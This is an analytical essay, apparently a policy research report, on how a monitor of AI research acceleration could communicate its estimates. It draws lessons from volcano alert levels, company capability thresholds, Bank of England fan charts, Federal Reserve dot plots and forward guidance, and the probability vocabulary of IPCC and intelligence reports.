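Volcanologists have more experience with alert levels, and their warnings are easier to check than terrorism warnings because no one can prevent an eruption. In 1991, as Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines showed signs of erupting, scientists created a five-level scale to simplify communication with local officials, who moved tens of thousands of people away before the main eruption. Other countries developed their own scales during the 1990s.

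The overall record is poor. Across 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries from 1990 to 2013, observatories did the following:

- In 39% of cases they never raised the level.
- In another 39% they raised it only after the eruption had begun.
- In 14% they raised it beforehand, but not to the highest level.
- In 5% they raised it step by step to an appropriately high level in time.

In the few remaining cases, observatories raised the alert level but lowered it again before the eruption. They did better with larger eruptions, giving some useful warning for about 30% of them.

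About a third of the alerts that volcano observatories issued were later lowered without an eruption. If those alerts count as justified by real unrest, the success rate rises to 55%. That figure seems to leave out eruptions that had no alert, and including them would reduce it to about 38%.

Better instruments helped volcano observatories warn of eruptions. Observatories gave some useful warning before 14% of eruptions at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, and before 43% at volcanoes with three or four seismometers and better measurements of ground movement. An AI monitor without access to developers' internal data is closer to the observatories with few instruments, and adding levels to its scale would not improve its warnings.

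Many volcano scales link levels to actions such as closing an area or evacuating a town. ESKP's *Volcanic Alert Systems* describes one that defines all five of its levels by the protective measures they require. This tells officials what to do, but scientists who choose a level are then partly choosing whether to evacuate. A scientist who thinks an evacuation would be premature has a reason to keep the level low, even if the seismic data support raising it. Some volcanologists would therefore prefer to publish probabilities and leave the decision to officials. If one of an AI monitor's levels automatically triggered a pause, the monitor would have the same kind of reason to avoid declaring it, and developers would lobby over the level as well as the pause.

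Alert levels can also be too rigid for a fast-changing hazard. When Mount St Helens became active in 1980, the US Geological Survey (USGS) found that a scheme modelled on weather warnings did not capture rapid changes, so it instead issued factual statements and outlooks several weeks ahead. In 2006 it replaced its observatories' local scales with a common one. *Standardising the USGS Volcano Alert Level System* attributes the difficulties that followed to a simple scale that did not suit the uncertain behaviour of volcanoes or the many agencies involved.

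There is still no international volcanic alert scale for people on the ground, and on some national scales level 1 is the most dangerous. *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, from the World Organisation of Volcano Observatories, attributes this to differences in volcanoes, monitoring and populations. Aviation does have an international colour code. Pilots everywhere face the same decision, whether to avoid the ash, which probably made agreement easier. A scale for AI might likewise work better if it served only the decision on joint slowing and did not also try to inform the public about AI risk in general.

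### Capability tiers and thresholds for self-improvement

By 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all covered risks from AI that improves itself, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). Such policies often sort models into tiers by capability. A tier is an alert level that a company issues mainly to itself, usually with a required response.

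Anthropic's first policy had the clearest link between level and action. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that each capability level required certain safeguards, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) puts notes on the safety levels in an appendix and organises the main text around risk reports, a safety roadmap and governance.

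Anthropic's risk reports rate risks with words such as "very low" and "low". In August 2026 two of the four ratings worsened, including misalignment, which went from "very low" to "low", but none went above "low", as ai.rud.is noted. The scale did not show that Anthropic had lost confidence in its rating for automated research. The *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. A reader who follows only whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold could miss these changes.

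OpenAI's threshold is higher. Its Preparedness Framework puts a model in the "Critical" tier for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes a generation of progress take one fifth as long as in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes several objections:

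- Six months at five times the old pace would already bring two and a half years of progress before the halt.
- The framework does not define a generation of progress or "several months", so an observer could hardly show that OpenAI had crossed the line.
- Self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the documentation for GPT-5.5 that no outside body had evaluated.
- OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable ones.

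The critique instead proposes halting development once an independent assessment finds that a model can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. It concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary. Its complaint about vague terms seems right, because a threshold that nobody can check is hardly a commitment.

The companies' different thresholds make it harder for them to slow down together. Anthropic's threshold is a factor of 2, so if a monitor found a factor of 3 at both companies, Anthropic would be over its threshold and OpenAI well short of its own, even before allowing for their different baselines. The clause about competitors adds to the difficulty by making OpenAI's restraint depend on what its rivals do, so a public tier does not assure those rivals that OpenAI will act on it.

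A Chinese proposal goes further in linking levels to actions. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts to build itself") sets out five regulatory tiers.

| What the AI does | What regulators would require |
|---|---|
| Ordinary research assistance | Nothing extra |
| Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and stored logs |
| Proposes hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limits on resources and permissions, mandatory outside tests |
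| Carries out most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audit |
| Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development; top-level security and joint international evaluation for every experiment |

These tiers depend on what the AI does in research, which an inspector might observe more directly than an acceleration factor. People would still dispute the boundaries between tiers. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share of the acceleration, and they would presumably also disagree about when AI carries out "most" of the research. The tiers also do not depend on the pace of progress, so a company in the fourth tier could be accelerating quickly or hardly at all.

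No common standard exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to work with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies to identify risk thresholds and ways to escalate the response. When the institute announced the project, with a grant of $875,000, it said there were no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. The first article in the project's series, Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, is about how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement.

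Most of these schemes describe how a level rises in much more detail than how it falls. That may be reasonable for capability, because a developer rarely loses an ability it has built. But the pace of progress can fall, and whether an alert about it ever ends depends on the baseline. If the pace doubles in 2026 and then stays at the new rate, the acceleration factor measured against 2024 will still be 2 in 2030, and an alert at that level will stay in force for as long as that rate holds. Measured against the pace two years earlier, the factor will be back at 1 by 2028, and the alert will end even though AI is advancing as fast as when the monitor raised it.

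## Publishing estimates as ranges: fan charts, dot plots and forward guidance

An alert level doesn't show how uncertain the monitor is. A monitor with commitment can get developers to believe its figures, so it could publish its uncertainty too. Central banks have the longest experience with this. The Bank of England's fan chart shows the uncertainty around one forecast, and the Federal Reserve's dot plot shows each policymaker's own forecast. With forward guidance, a central bank tells the public what it expects or intends to do with interest rates.

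### How a fan chart works

The Bank of England published its first fan chart for inflation in February 1996. For each future quarter it starts from a probability distribution with three settings: the most likely value *m*, the spread and the skew. The distribution joins halves of two normal curves with different widths:

density at *x* = *A* × exp(−(*x* − *m*)² / 2σ²), with σ = σ₁ below *m* and σ = σ₂ above it

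Here *A* is a constant that makes the total probability 1. If σ₂ is larger than σ₁, the fan leans upwards. According to *The Inflation Report Projections* (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, 1998), the Bank starts with a spread based on its forecast errors over the previous ten years, and policymakers then adjust that spread by judgement. In later versions, the darkest band holds 30% of the probability, the next pair of bands another 30% and the lightest pair another 30%. The remaining 10% lies outside the fan.

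Anyone can check such bands against what happens. *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties* (Wallis, 2004) found that the Bank had overstated its uncertainty about inflation a year ahead. The Bank later had the opposite problem, when inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above the fan it had drawn a year before. Past errors are a poor guide to how wide the bands should be when the economy starts to behave differently, and a monitor of AI acceleration would be looking for that kind of change.

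Ranges may also make it harder for an audience to agree. *Should Central Banks Communicate Uncertainty in Their Projections?* (Rholes and Petersen, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants' inflation forecasts converged more when they were shown single-number projections than when they were shown ranges. This is a drawback for joint slowing, which depends on each developer predicting how the other will read an announcement, although a single number can also lead them to agree on something false.

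Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in April 2024 and recommended dropping the fan charts. He thought their conceptual basis was weak, they told readers little that the Bank could not say more directly, and they got little attention from the public. He preferred scenarios, which describe what would happen to the economy and to policy if a particular assumption failed. The Bank agreed to act on all his recommendations. In November 2024 it set out three cases for how long price pressures would persist, and in November 2025 it began publishing a statement from each policymaker, by name, in its minutes.

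### A fan chart for Anthropic

The table below turns METR's figures for Anthropic into two fans. One uses the 95% interval for the company's capability index, 1.5 to 2.8 around an estimate of 1.9. The other uses METR's overall judgement of about 2, with 1.3 and 3 as values that would not surprise METR. METR gave no probability for that range, so the 80% used in the table is an assumption. Both fans put half the probability on each side of the central figure and use a logarithmic scale.

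| Probability inside the band | Acceleration factor, index only | Acceleration factor, METR's overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 to 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| 60% | 1.7 to 2.2 | 1.5 to 2.6 |
| 90% | 1.6 to 2.6 | 1.2 to 3.4 |

If METR had 60% in mind rather than the assumed 80%, the widest band would run from 0.9 to 4.4 and would include the possibility that Anthropic had slowed down. A monitor that offers an informal range should therefore attach a probability to it.

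A finished chart would have dates along the bottom. If the current pace held, the index-only fan would show Anthropic making 1.6 to 2.6 years of progress, measured at the earlier pace, over the next twelve months. The pace may well change, so the published fan should widen faster than the index-only one. The Bank of England could start from ten years of its own forecast errors, but nobody has a comparable record for AI acceleration.

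### What a confidence interval leaves out

An interval around one measure does not account for the possibility that the analyst chose the wrong measure or fitted the wrong curve. METR's estimates for the index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the chart and found another plausible fit, with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

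If a reader gives 80% of the weight to METR's main analysis and 10% to each of the extremes, 1.1 and 2.9, with the same error around each, the 95% interval widens from 1.5–2.8 to roughly 1.0–3.3. The chance that the factor is above 2 rises only from 40% to 42%, but the chance that it is above 3 rises from 1% to 5%. The published interval doesn't show that second increase, which a developer needs to know about if it would slow down only in response to extreme acceleration.

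Some quantities are less sensitive to such choices. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon's doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tested. This is because an error that affects all models equally mostly cancels out, though an error that grows with the difficulty of the task would not.

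Even a robust trend can be hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

OpenAI's data on its own research have the same problem. In the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided, up from 23% in March. (The hours are the time a person would need.) If the October figure came from 1,000 tasks, a standard 95% interval would be about 43% to 49%. That looks precise, but it leaves open what the rise means:

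- The success rate doubled.
- The failure rate fell from 77% to 54%, a factor of 1.4.
- The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, rose by a factor of 2.9.

None of these is an acceleration factor, because two success rates give only one rate of change. A monitor would also need the rate of change in an earlier period to tell whether progress had sped up.

The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reported that the agents failed 75% of complex tasks in inference code, the software that runs finished models. If researchers had delegated only these two kinds of work, and 39% of the tasks were training-run checks, the overall success rate would be 46%. Raising the share of checks to 60% would lift the rate to 57%, even if the agents did not improve.

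The actual mix of tasks may have changed the other way. In the September instalment, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which would make the rise in success understate the agents' improvement. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and the analysis excluded uncertain outcomes. OpenAI also warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with such measures, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

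### Seven for OpenAI and two for Anthropic

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and carry out tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed the loss as a shared measure for safety standards and accepted that publishing it would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

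Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, take the probability *p* that the model gave to the correct token, then average the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

OpenAI's figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These three figures correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

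METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of losses, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from about 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

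The factor is so large partly because the earlier rate was so small. If the loss had fallen just 0.01 a year faster before 2026, at 0.032 a year, the factor would be 4.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A monitor that used only those two models for its earlier period would be dividing by a number close to zero.

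OpenAI's models did improve in those years, mostly through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, so the loss didn't reflect most of the improvement.

A made-up example shows how factors of seven and two could both be correct. Suppose a capability index gains 15 points a year, 2 from pretraining and 13 from reinforcement learning. If pretraining's contribution becomes seven times as large and reinforcement learning's stays the same, the index gains 14 + 13 = 27 points a year, which is 1.8 times the original rate.

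The two published figures are even less comparable because they also describe different companies. METR's factor of about two is for Anthropic, on a measure that includes the effects of reinforcement learning, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. The factor of seven is for OpenAI, on pretraining alone, compared with 2022 to 2025. Readers therefore can't infer that OpenAI is accelerating three and a half times as much as Anthropic.

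It is harder to explain why METR found no break in Epoch's capability index or its own when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and that OpenAI's progress had shifted between this ability and pretraining. In the example, if the gain from reinforcement learning fell to 1 point as the gain from pretraining rose to 14, the index would still grow by 15 points a year. METR presented this as a possible explanation in a note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its research reports.

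*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December, which makes a closer comparison possible. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before then. The companies measured loss on different texts, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, and only roughly.

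The cause of each break is a separate dispute. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. That would make the loss fall steeply without any contribution from AI, though presumably not for long. For Anthropic, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend had also roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models and AI agents were too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 might be the same one-off gain arriving later. METR's view that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026 rests partly on redacted evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

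A careful monitor would publish a separate fan for each measure, labelled with the developer and the earlier period. It should also publish measures that show no acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined the 2024 speed-up on four metrics and found that a single straight line still fitted one of them best, possibly because models get only five attempts and no outside tools on that test.

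### Dot plots and disagreement

The Federal Reserve has published its dot plot since January 2012. Four times a year, each of up to 19 policymakers submits the interest rate they would consider appropriate at the end of the current year and each of the next few years, and in the longer run. The chart shows each answer as an anonymous dot. Each dot is one person's view of the right policy, given their own forecast of the economy, and the committee has not agreed to any of the dots.

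Investors tend to read the median dot as a plan. When the dots moved up in March 2014, bond yields rose, and Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, told reporters that the dots were not the committee's main way of communicating policy. The Fed reviewed its strategy and communications in 2025 but kept the dot plot.

People also mistake the spread of the dots for the uncertainty. The spread shows how much the policymakers disagree, and the dots have no error bars to show how unsure each policymaker is. In December 2021 every dot for the end of 2022 lay between 0.4% and 1.1%, but the actual rate was about 4.4%.

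A dot plot of views on AI acceleration might have used these entries in 2026:

| Assessor | Estimate | What the assessor was estimating |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt | 1.15 to 1.3 | Speed-up expected for the year |
| Anthropic, September | At least 1.5 | Speed-up at Anthropic |
| dprkay | 1.63, after a jump | Growth of Anthropic's index since Mythos |
| METR, all developers' models included | 1.4 | Growth of the capability index |
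| METR, overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 unsurprising) | Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks |

These dots do not belong on one chart, because the assessors were answering different questions. The Fed's policymakers all fill in the same form on the same date. A monitor's assessors would have to do the same, using a form that specifies the measure, the developer and the earlier period. The monitor should ask each of them for a range as well as a best guess.

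The form should also separate the pace of progress from the productivity of staff. In the spring, Greenblatt thought AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, while the researchers put the figure at 4. Todd estimated that a 1.6-fold productivity gain would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, and Anthropic thought even a fourfold gain would speed it up by a factor of less than 2. A chart that mixed the two measures would greatly exaggerate the disagreement.

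A good dot plot would still show readers of METR's report, which gave the conclusion of "most of the team", how many members disagreed and by how much. Keeping the dots anonymous would be difficult, though, because so few people have inside access. Anonymity can fail even at the Fed, where Stephen Miran, a new governor, acknowledged that an unusually low dot in September 2025 was his.

Publishing assessors' disagreement can make it harder for developers to slow down together. Suppose ten assessors each estimate the probability of danger in the running example, and four choose 80% while six choose 35%. The average is 53%, just above the 50% at which a developer slows if it is sure its rival will. But a developer that wants to race can cite the majority at 35%, and its rival knows this. The monitor would do better to publish a combined estimate as well and explain how it was reached, so that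 developers do not each choose their own summary.

### Forecasts and promises

Forward guidance is what a central bank says about its own future actions. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle, forecasts the economy and the policy that will probably follow. Odyssean guidance, named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not change course, is a promise. In August 2011 the Fed wrote that conditions were likely to warrant very low rates at least until mid-2013. Readers could take that as a promise of low rates, which is a reason to invest, or as a forecast of a weak economy, which is a reason not to.

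Central bank statements about future interest rates have large effects on markets. Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson (2005), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, separated surprises about the current interest rate from surprises about its future path. Surprises about the path, which came mostly from the Fed's statements, accounted for more than three quarters of the explainable response of five- and ten-year bond yields.

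Campbell and his co-authors found that when the Fed signalled higher rates than expected, private forecasters lowered their predictions of unemployment, although higher rates should raise it. The forecasters had apparently concluded that the Fed knew something good about the economy. *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"* (Bauer and Swanson, 2023) argues instead that the Fed and the forecasters were both reacting to the same earlier economic news. Similarly, the people who revised their AI forecasts in November may have been reacting to the same earlier news as METR, rather than to METR itself.

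A monitor's forecasts of acceleration are Delphic, and they could backfire in a similar way. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A government may read that finding as a reason for restraint, while a competitor may read it as a sign that automated research is worth pursuing quickly.

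Developers can make Odyssean promises because they control their own pace. In September, OpenAI wrote that it would respond to unacceptable risks "including by slowing or stopping" development, and reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Under Pachocki's more precise proposal, developers would commit not to cross common limits, based on loss and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

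Promises tied to a single measure have a poor record. In August 2013 the Bank of England said it would not consider raising interest rates until unemployment fell to 7%, which it expected to take about three years. Unemployment reached that level within months, but the Bank still thought the economy was too weak for a rate rise, so it had to replace the guidance.

A limit on pretraining loss could fail because developers would work around it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) supported such a limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* but preferred other proposals, partly because a company could train a very capable model that scores badly on the chosen text. Anthropic also warned that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning. OpenAI's data make that kind of substitution plausible. When it restricted work on its Astra model in August,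 the computing power for reinforcement learning on that class of model fell 59.2% in a week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the reduction.

A monitor can make promises about its own conduct, such as which measures it will publish, which earlier period it will use for comparison and what evidence would change its assessment. It can also promise to keep publishing a measure that has become inconvenient, and to score its old fan charts against what happened. It cannot promise that anyone will slow down, because it does not control training runs or the law.

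A monitor should not promise a path for its own probability of danger. The Fed can expect to raise interest rates next year because it decides when to raise them, but a probability should already include everything the monitor expects to learn. If the monitor puts the danger at 29% today but expects its estimate next quarter to average 40%, it should publish 40% now. It can, however, estimate the acceleration factor at 2 today and forecast 3 for next year without contradiction.

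## Probability words and caution in consensus reports

Expert panels mostly express uncertainty in words such as "likely" or "plausible", and a monitor that worked like a panel would probably do the same. A group can agree on a word more easily than on a number, partly because each member can take the word to mean something slightly different. Readers can also interpret the word differently, which is a problem if two developers each have to predict how the other will read a warning.

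### Sherman Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent, whose office had produced the estimate, what the phrase meant. Kent said he meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds.

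Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording with him what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20% and the highest about 80%. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes his attempt to fix the meanings of such words, with "almost certain" at about 93% and "probable" at about 75%, each with a margin. Many colleagues resisted, and Kent called them the poets. All US intelligence agencies have had a common numerical scale for probability words since 2015, when the government reissued Intelligence Community Directive 203, its standards for analysts.

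### Two official scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, uses many of the same words as the directive but defines them differently.

| IPCC term | Probability | Directive 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
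| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

Intelligence analysts can call an event with a probability of 85% "very likely", but climate scientists use a scale with a higher threshold for that term. An international monitor would have readers used to each scale, so it could not assume that they all knew which one it was using.

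The IPCC's ranges also overlap. A result with a 95% probability is both "very likely" and "likely", since "likely" covers everything from 66% up. A cautious author can therefore choose the weaker term without writing anything false. Under the directive, "likely" stops at 80%, so using it for the same result would be a mistake that a reviewer could point out. Ranges that do not overlap are safer for a monitor whose staff might feel pressure to tone down their findings.

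### How readers interpret the terms

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether people read the IPCC's probability terms as the IPCC defines them. In the study, 223 volunteers read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability each conveyed. Some saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical range printed beside the word.

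Readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean less probable and "very unlikely" to mean more probable. Access to the IPCC's table of definitions helped little. Printing the numerical range in the sentence brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning and to one another.

The team repeated the work in 2012 with a national sample of more than 500 American adults and found that interpretations also varied with people's political ideology and beliefs about climate change. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) then covered more than 10,000 people in 25 samples across 24 countries and 17 languages. The pull towards 50% appeared throughout, and printing the range reduced it, as it had before. Printing the range also made interpretations more alike across languages,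 which would matter if a monitor wanted American and Chinese developers to respond to the same warning.

*Verbal Probabilities: Very Likely to Be Somewhat More Confusing Than Numbers* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar test of the intelligence scale with 924 people. With words alone, 32% of readings matched the directive's ranges on average. Printing the range in brackets in the sentence raised this to 66%, the best result of any format tested. Neither a table that readers could click to open nor a note that appeared when they moved the mouse over the word gave a substantial improvement.

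These experiments tested members of the public, and a developer's policy staff would read more carefully. But even small misreadings can matter near a threshold. Suppose a monitor puts the danger at 92% and writes "very likely" in the IPCC's sense, but a developer takes it to mean 70%. In the running example, that developer would race if it expected its rival to race. If it had known the monitor's actual figure, it would have slowed down whatever its rival did.

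### Confidence in the evidence

Both institutions also have a separate scale for how good the evidence is. The IPCC rates confidence in five steps from "very low" to "very high", based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Confidence is different from probability. For example, a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but anyone who has tested the coin can have very high confidence in that figure.

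The IPCC once defined confidence as a probability. In its 2007 report, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, and "medium confidence" meant about 5 in 10. The IPCC dropped those numbers for its next assessment, after an outside review in 2010 criticised how authors had used the scale.

Defining likelihood terms numerically has not ended the confusion about them. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Levels and Likelihood Terms in IPCC Reports*, surveyed experts who had written IPCC reports. Even these experts gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than when it came with "high confidence", and their ranges only partly matched the official guidance.

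Directive 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. In January 2025 the CIA combined the two when it assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one. A reader could easily think the CIA considered a research-related origin improbable, but the CIA had put its probability above 50%, and "low confidence" meant that the evidence was weak.

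Low confidence matters to a developer mainly because the monitor's estimate could soon change. If a monitor puts the danger at 35% with high confidence, new evidence will probably not move the figure much, but with low confidence the figure could be 5% or 80% in six months. Low confidence therefore gives the developer more reason to prepare for a slowdown it does not yet want. A monitor could state directly how far it expects its estimate to move.

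### Why a panel might understate a danger

Suppose the ten assessors from the dot plot example, who were split between 35% and 80% and averaged 53%, had to agree on one sentence. All ten would accept both "at least 35%" and "at most 80%". Requiring agreement therefore makes the report vague, but does not by itself push it in either direction. The report understates what the group believes if it uses "at least 35%" as the headline.

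Experts may choose the floor because they fear being called alarmist. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?*, argued that climate scientists lean towards less alarming predictions for a related reason. Scientists value restraint, scepticism and moderation, so they hold dramatic results to a higher standard than dull ones.

Governments can also weaken a text. They approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line and by consensus, with scientists present to defend the science. In 2014, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with final versions and found that government review and approval usually made summaries longer, by 17% to 53% in recent reports.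 Text shrank mainly where the subject was politically sensitive and governments could not agree. The best-known deletions were about who was responsible for emissions, not how bad warming would be. If governments approved an AI monitor's text in the same way, they might be most likely to weaken the passages naming the countries or companies that were accelerating.

### Testing the claim of "least drama"

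Brysse and colleagues' best evidence is on sea level. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any future speed-up in the flow of ice sheets because the science was too unsettled to give a figure. The report stated this omission, but the range was repeated more widely than the caveat. *Comparing Climate Projections to Observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) found that the sea had been rising by 3.2 millimetres a year, 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate of 2.0.

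The same comparison found that the IPCC's temperature projections had been about right. The panel's first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued to grow as usual. The world warmed by about 0.2°C per decade, partly because greenhouse gases increased less than the panel had assumed. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) checked 17 temperature projections, some of them the IPCC's. Ten matched what happened, and 14 did after the researchers accounted for the actual amounts of greenhouse gas and other influences.

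Consensus reports sometimes overstate risks too. The IPCC's 2007 assessment included a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which had no scientific basis and which the IPCC later withdrew.

*Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era* (Törnqvist, Conrad and colleagues, 2025) also complicates the sea-level case by checking the projection in the IPCC's 1996 report. The report had projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and the actual rise was about 9. But it had underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, and other errors partly offset this.

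Climate assessments therefore do not seem to lean towards least drama in general. They did understate ice-sheet loss, which was poorly understood and could speed up suddenly, because authors who could not agree on a number left it out. The IPCC's 2021 report handled ice sheets better by keeping its main range and adding that it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. AI doing AI research is also poorly understood and could speed up suddenly. A monitor can take the same approach to a severe case that its experts cannot quantify.

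### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Its second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel, whose members give only technical feedback. The writers control the text, so line-by-line approval cannot explain any caution in it.

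*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it is "unclear" how much AI will speed up its own development. It calls four OECD scenarios "plausible", in which progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates dramatically, but gives none of them a probability. Because "plausible" has no range attached, a reader cannot tell whether dramatic acceleration has a 5% or a 50% chance.

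They did give numbers from a pilot study that asked forecasters whether AI would make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, an acceleration factor of 3. The median AI forecasting expert put the chance at 20%, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong record) put it at 8%. The estimate, presumably the superforecasters', rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms people on month-long research projects.

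On either official scale, 8% is "very unlikely". The vague word made acceleration sound more probable than the forecasters thought, so vague wording does not always understate a probability. METR later estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic, but that doesn't show the forecasters were wrong, because it is below 3 and covers only one company.

The report stated where experts differed and listed gaps in the evidence. Printing both groups' medians was more useful than writing "experts disagree", which could describe a split between 8% and 20% or between 1% and 90%. But the medians do not show how much people disagreed within each group.

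Another of its forecasts already looks too cautious. Experts had given AI a 50% chance of solving 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, by 2030. By spring 2026, the best published score on the benchmark's first three tiers, which include much harder problems, had reached 88%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body of 40 scientists. This is only one benchmark, and the forecast came from a survey rather than the report itself, but the error is the kind that "least drama" would predict.

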